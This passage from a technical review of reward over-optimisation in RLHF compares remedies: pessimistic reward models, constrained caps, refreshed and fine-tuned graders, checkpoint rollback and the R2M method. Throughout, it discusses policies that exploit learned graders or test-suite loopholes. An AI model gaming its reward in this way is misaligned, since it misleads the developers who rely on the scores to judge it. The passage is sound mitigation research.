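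The same problem can make a checkpoint test unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, and also with PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation. A trusted score should therefore come from different data than the proxy.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes correcting overrated answers by repeatedly sampling answers that score highly and training the reward model to score them lower, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons. Because this method doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, it could in principle correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares. It may also lower the scores of good answers of a kind that the comparisons don't cover.

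### Capping each part of the reward

Developers often build a reward from several scores, each for a different aspect of quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, cap each score at the point where it stops tracking quality. The policy then trains on

$$r_0 - \sum_i \mu_i\,(r_i - \theta_i)$$

where $r_i$ is one of the scores, $\theta_i$ is its cap and $r_0$ is whatever the developer wants to maximise within the caps. The multiplier $\mu_i$ rises while a score is above its cap, so exceeding the cap becomes steadily more expensive until the policy comes back. In the earlier example where the scorer rewards only length, a cap of 3 points would hold the average at the ideal 300 words.

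When training uses several scores, capping one that becomes unreliable lets the others keep improving, whereas early stopping ends improvement in all of them.

The caps are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method for a single reward model. The researchers first trained several policies with no KL penalty, plotted their progress against a gold model, and chose the most conservative of the turning points. A developer who follows this procedure has to over-optimise several policies before training the final one, and needs a gold score throughout.

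The caps on the individual scores also depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the scores strongly affects where the turning points lie, so a cap tuned for one score alone may be wrong when the scores are combined. Their adaptive version searches for the caps during a single run, which avoids the separate over-optimised runs, but it still needs some measure of quality to guide the search.

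### Refreshing the grader

Ye and Benton train the policy against a grader until the expert's scores fall, then collect expert feedback on the policy's latest answers, update the grader and resume training. The feedback covers the kind of answers the policy now writes, which the old grader may never have been trained on.

In the prompting version, a strong model turns about ten expert critiques into a rubric. The researchers generated 10 or 20 candidate rubrics in parallel, measured how well each agreed with the expert on 800 to 960 scored answers, and averaged the grades from the best three. They could test every candidate on the same scored answers, so trying more candidates took no extra expert time. Most of the expert time went to these comparisons and to testing checkpoints.

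In the fine-tuning version, the grader learns to reproduce the expert's written critique as well as the score. The smallest budget for stories was 3,000 critiques before training and 1,500 more every 500 steps. The largest was 20,000 before training and 10,000 more every 800 steps.

| Task | Grader | Gap recovered | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Original prompt, best checkpoint | 8% | checks only |
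| Stories | Refreshed rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, smaller budgets | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, largest budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | Original prompt, best checkpoint | 39% | checks only |
| Research plans | Refreshed rubrics | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

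*The gap is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 samples.*

Direct training eventually made the model's answers become too similar, and the researchers chose a cut-off before that happened. A recovery of 100% means reaching the score at that cut-off, which might not be the best possible score.

Repeated rounds of prompting helped little. On stories, rubrics brought no substantial improvement after the first refresh, and in later rounds the grader gave nearly every story close to the top score. On research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original prompt. In their estimate for repeated rounds, Gao and colleagues assumed that each new reward model would be as good a guide as the first, which clearly wasn't true here.

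Fine-tuning the grader on a small number of critiques made it agree with the expert less than before, and Ye and Benton needed thousands of critiques before fine-tuning helped.

A grader that learned only the expert's numerical scores did much worse, even though it had as much data as the largest budget provided. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A grader that learned from the critiques with the scores removed did as well as one that had both, so for this task at least, the expert's critiques were more useful than the scores. This helps in practice because people find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to score thousands of stories consistently out of 100.

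### Going back instead of repairing

Ye and Benton kept testing for over-optimisation because they found it hard to reverse. After 350 steps of training on stories, even a newly updated prompt generally agreed with the expert less than prompts had at the start. On research plans, over-optimisation came more suddenly, and further prompt updates often did not improve agreement.

Restarting from the original policy worked better. In one test, the researchers trained that policy against fine-tuned graders saved from different rounds. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the original policy's answers, didn't. The later graders had learned from the kinds of answers training produces, so they stayed reliable longer. A developer who has passed the peak should therefore keep the new feedback but return to an earlier checkpoint,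 much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Letting the reward model read the policy's internal state

Because collecting expert feedback is slow, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without that feedback. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as its text. These hidden states are the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes an answer. A small attention module extracts the useful information from them and blends it into the reward model's own representation, giving that information more weight as training goes on.

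After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected answer. It then uses these pairs to adjust the reward model's attention module and scoring layer, leaving the rest of the model frozen. Late in training, answers to the same prompt grow alike and their scores bunch together, so an extra term in the loss spreads the scores out. The researchers report that these steps add little time or memory.

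They tested it with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.8% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 26.4% |
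| R2M | 38.2% |

The noise control shows that the hidden states carried real information. The gain didn't come from longer answers either, because the R2M policy's answers were shorter on average than those from the policy trained on a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

R2M's weak point is its labels, which come from the reward model's own scores. If an exploit scores highest, R2M marks it as the preferred answer and trains the reward model to score it even higher. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. The rise in accuracy on held-out comparisons suggests that this wasn't the main effect here, but those comparisons contain few of the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. R2M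 also moved the policy further from its starting point. The results compare finished policies and don't track a trusted score through training, so they show that R2M produces a better model after a fixed budget, but not whether the peak comes later.

### Which remedies move the peak

A remedy has moved the peak only if it scores higher on the same trusted measure than the best checkpoint of an ordinary run. Beating the last checkpoint isn't enough, because stopping the ordinary run earlier might have given the same improvement.

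| Remedy | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|
| Testing checkpoints | Locates it |
| KL penalty | Sets where the run settles; little evidence that it raises the peak |
| Cap on a single reward | Holds the run near a peak found beforehand |
| Caps on several rewards | Can raise it, because uncapped scores keep improving |
| Ensemble | Raises it where the members disagree, but not where they share an error |
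| Refreshed rubrics | Raised it for stories, not for research plans |
| Fine-tuned grader, refreshed | Raised it in both tasks |
| R2M | Better final policies; effect on the peak unknown |

Ye and Benton's comparison passes this test most clearly, because its 8% and 39% figures come from the best checkpoints of ordinary runs. However, it used only one or two seeds per method.

All of these experiments used learned graders. When the grader is a test suite, a developer can also close the loophole, or delay exploits by changing the order of the problems, as in the SimHack runs.

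An improved reward delays the peak and lets a run go on for longer, but the developer still has to test checkpoints to know when to stop. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders stayed reliable enough to be updated on a fixed schedule, but training still became unstable in later rounds with the smaller budgets.
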